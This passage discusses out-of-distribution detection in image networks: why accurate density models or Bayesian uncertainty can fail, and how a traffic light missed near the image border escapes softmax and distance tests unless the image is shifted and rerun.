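Modelling the ordinary data more accurately does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, ranks smaller values as more ordinary and reaches 0.92. It does better because the OOD values happen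 to be mostly larger than the ordinary ones, which nobody could learn from the ordinary data.

They extend the objection to ensembles and Bayesian networks. They argue that with unlimited ordinary data, uncertainty about the weights disappears, while out-of-distribution images still exist. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection of such images got worse as the training set grew. But the general argument assumes that the data eventually determine every weight, which is not true of the weights applied to a pixel that is 0 in every ordinary image.

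The estimate of the error that no detector can avoid may also be too high. It comes from the simple classifier trained on both ordinary and OOD features, which can draw only a flat boundary between them. A detector that drew a curved boundary might make fewer errors with the same features. For ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from unseen classes, the estimate was more than 5 per cent even with the largest DINOv2 model.

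A more practical reply is that users often want to know whether a prediction is wrong, not where the image came from. If an ordinary photograph shows both a dog and a ball, flagging it counts as a false alarm in an OOD test but may warn the user of a wrong label. The network's uncertainty about the label is relevant for this purpose, and Shin and Kim's results show that confidence ranks errors fairly well. However, confidence doesn't reveal the error when a network confidently calls a dog a cat because it has never learned the difference.

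### A familiar object missed near the border

None of these detectors is designed for the missed traffic light. The road scene around it is ordinary and the light covers a tiny part of the frame, so a score for the whole image would change very little when the light moved into the blind band. The system would most likely accept the image.

Checking each location separately might not help either, because the padding raises the background score in the blind band. If the scores at a location are softmax probabilities, with 0.07 for a light and 0.93 for background, the confidence is 0.93. The maximum-softmax test would then treat a missed light as a correct background prediction.

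A distance test at each location is more likely to work, because a light in the band may produce features unlike those of the sky or trees that usually appear there. The test would not flag the padding artefact itself, because every training image contained it. But if the artefact makes the light's features resemble those of the background, the test will fail for the reason Shin and Kim give, which is that the input looks typical of the wrong class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also warn that their comparison of scores may not apply to object detection, because it used only classifiers.

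More generally, Li and colleagues note that designers want a convolutional network to respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears, but a network that does this gives no sign that the object has moved. Real networks do not fully achieve this near the border, where Mask R-CNN was less confident about the objects it found. A user can treat lower confidence as a warning that a reported object is uncertain, but it does not reveal objects the network has missed.

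A more direct check is to shift the image a few pixels and run the network again, as Alsallakh and colleagues did with the traffic light. A disagreement between the two runs reveals the problem without any measure of how unfamiliar the image is, but the check requires running the network twice.
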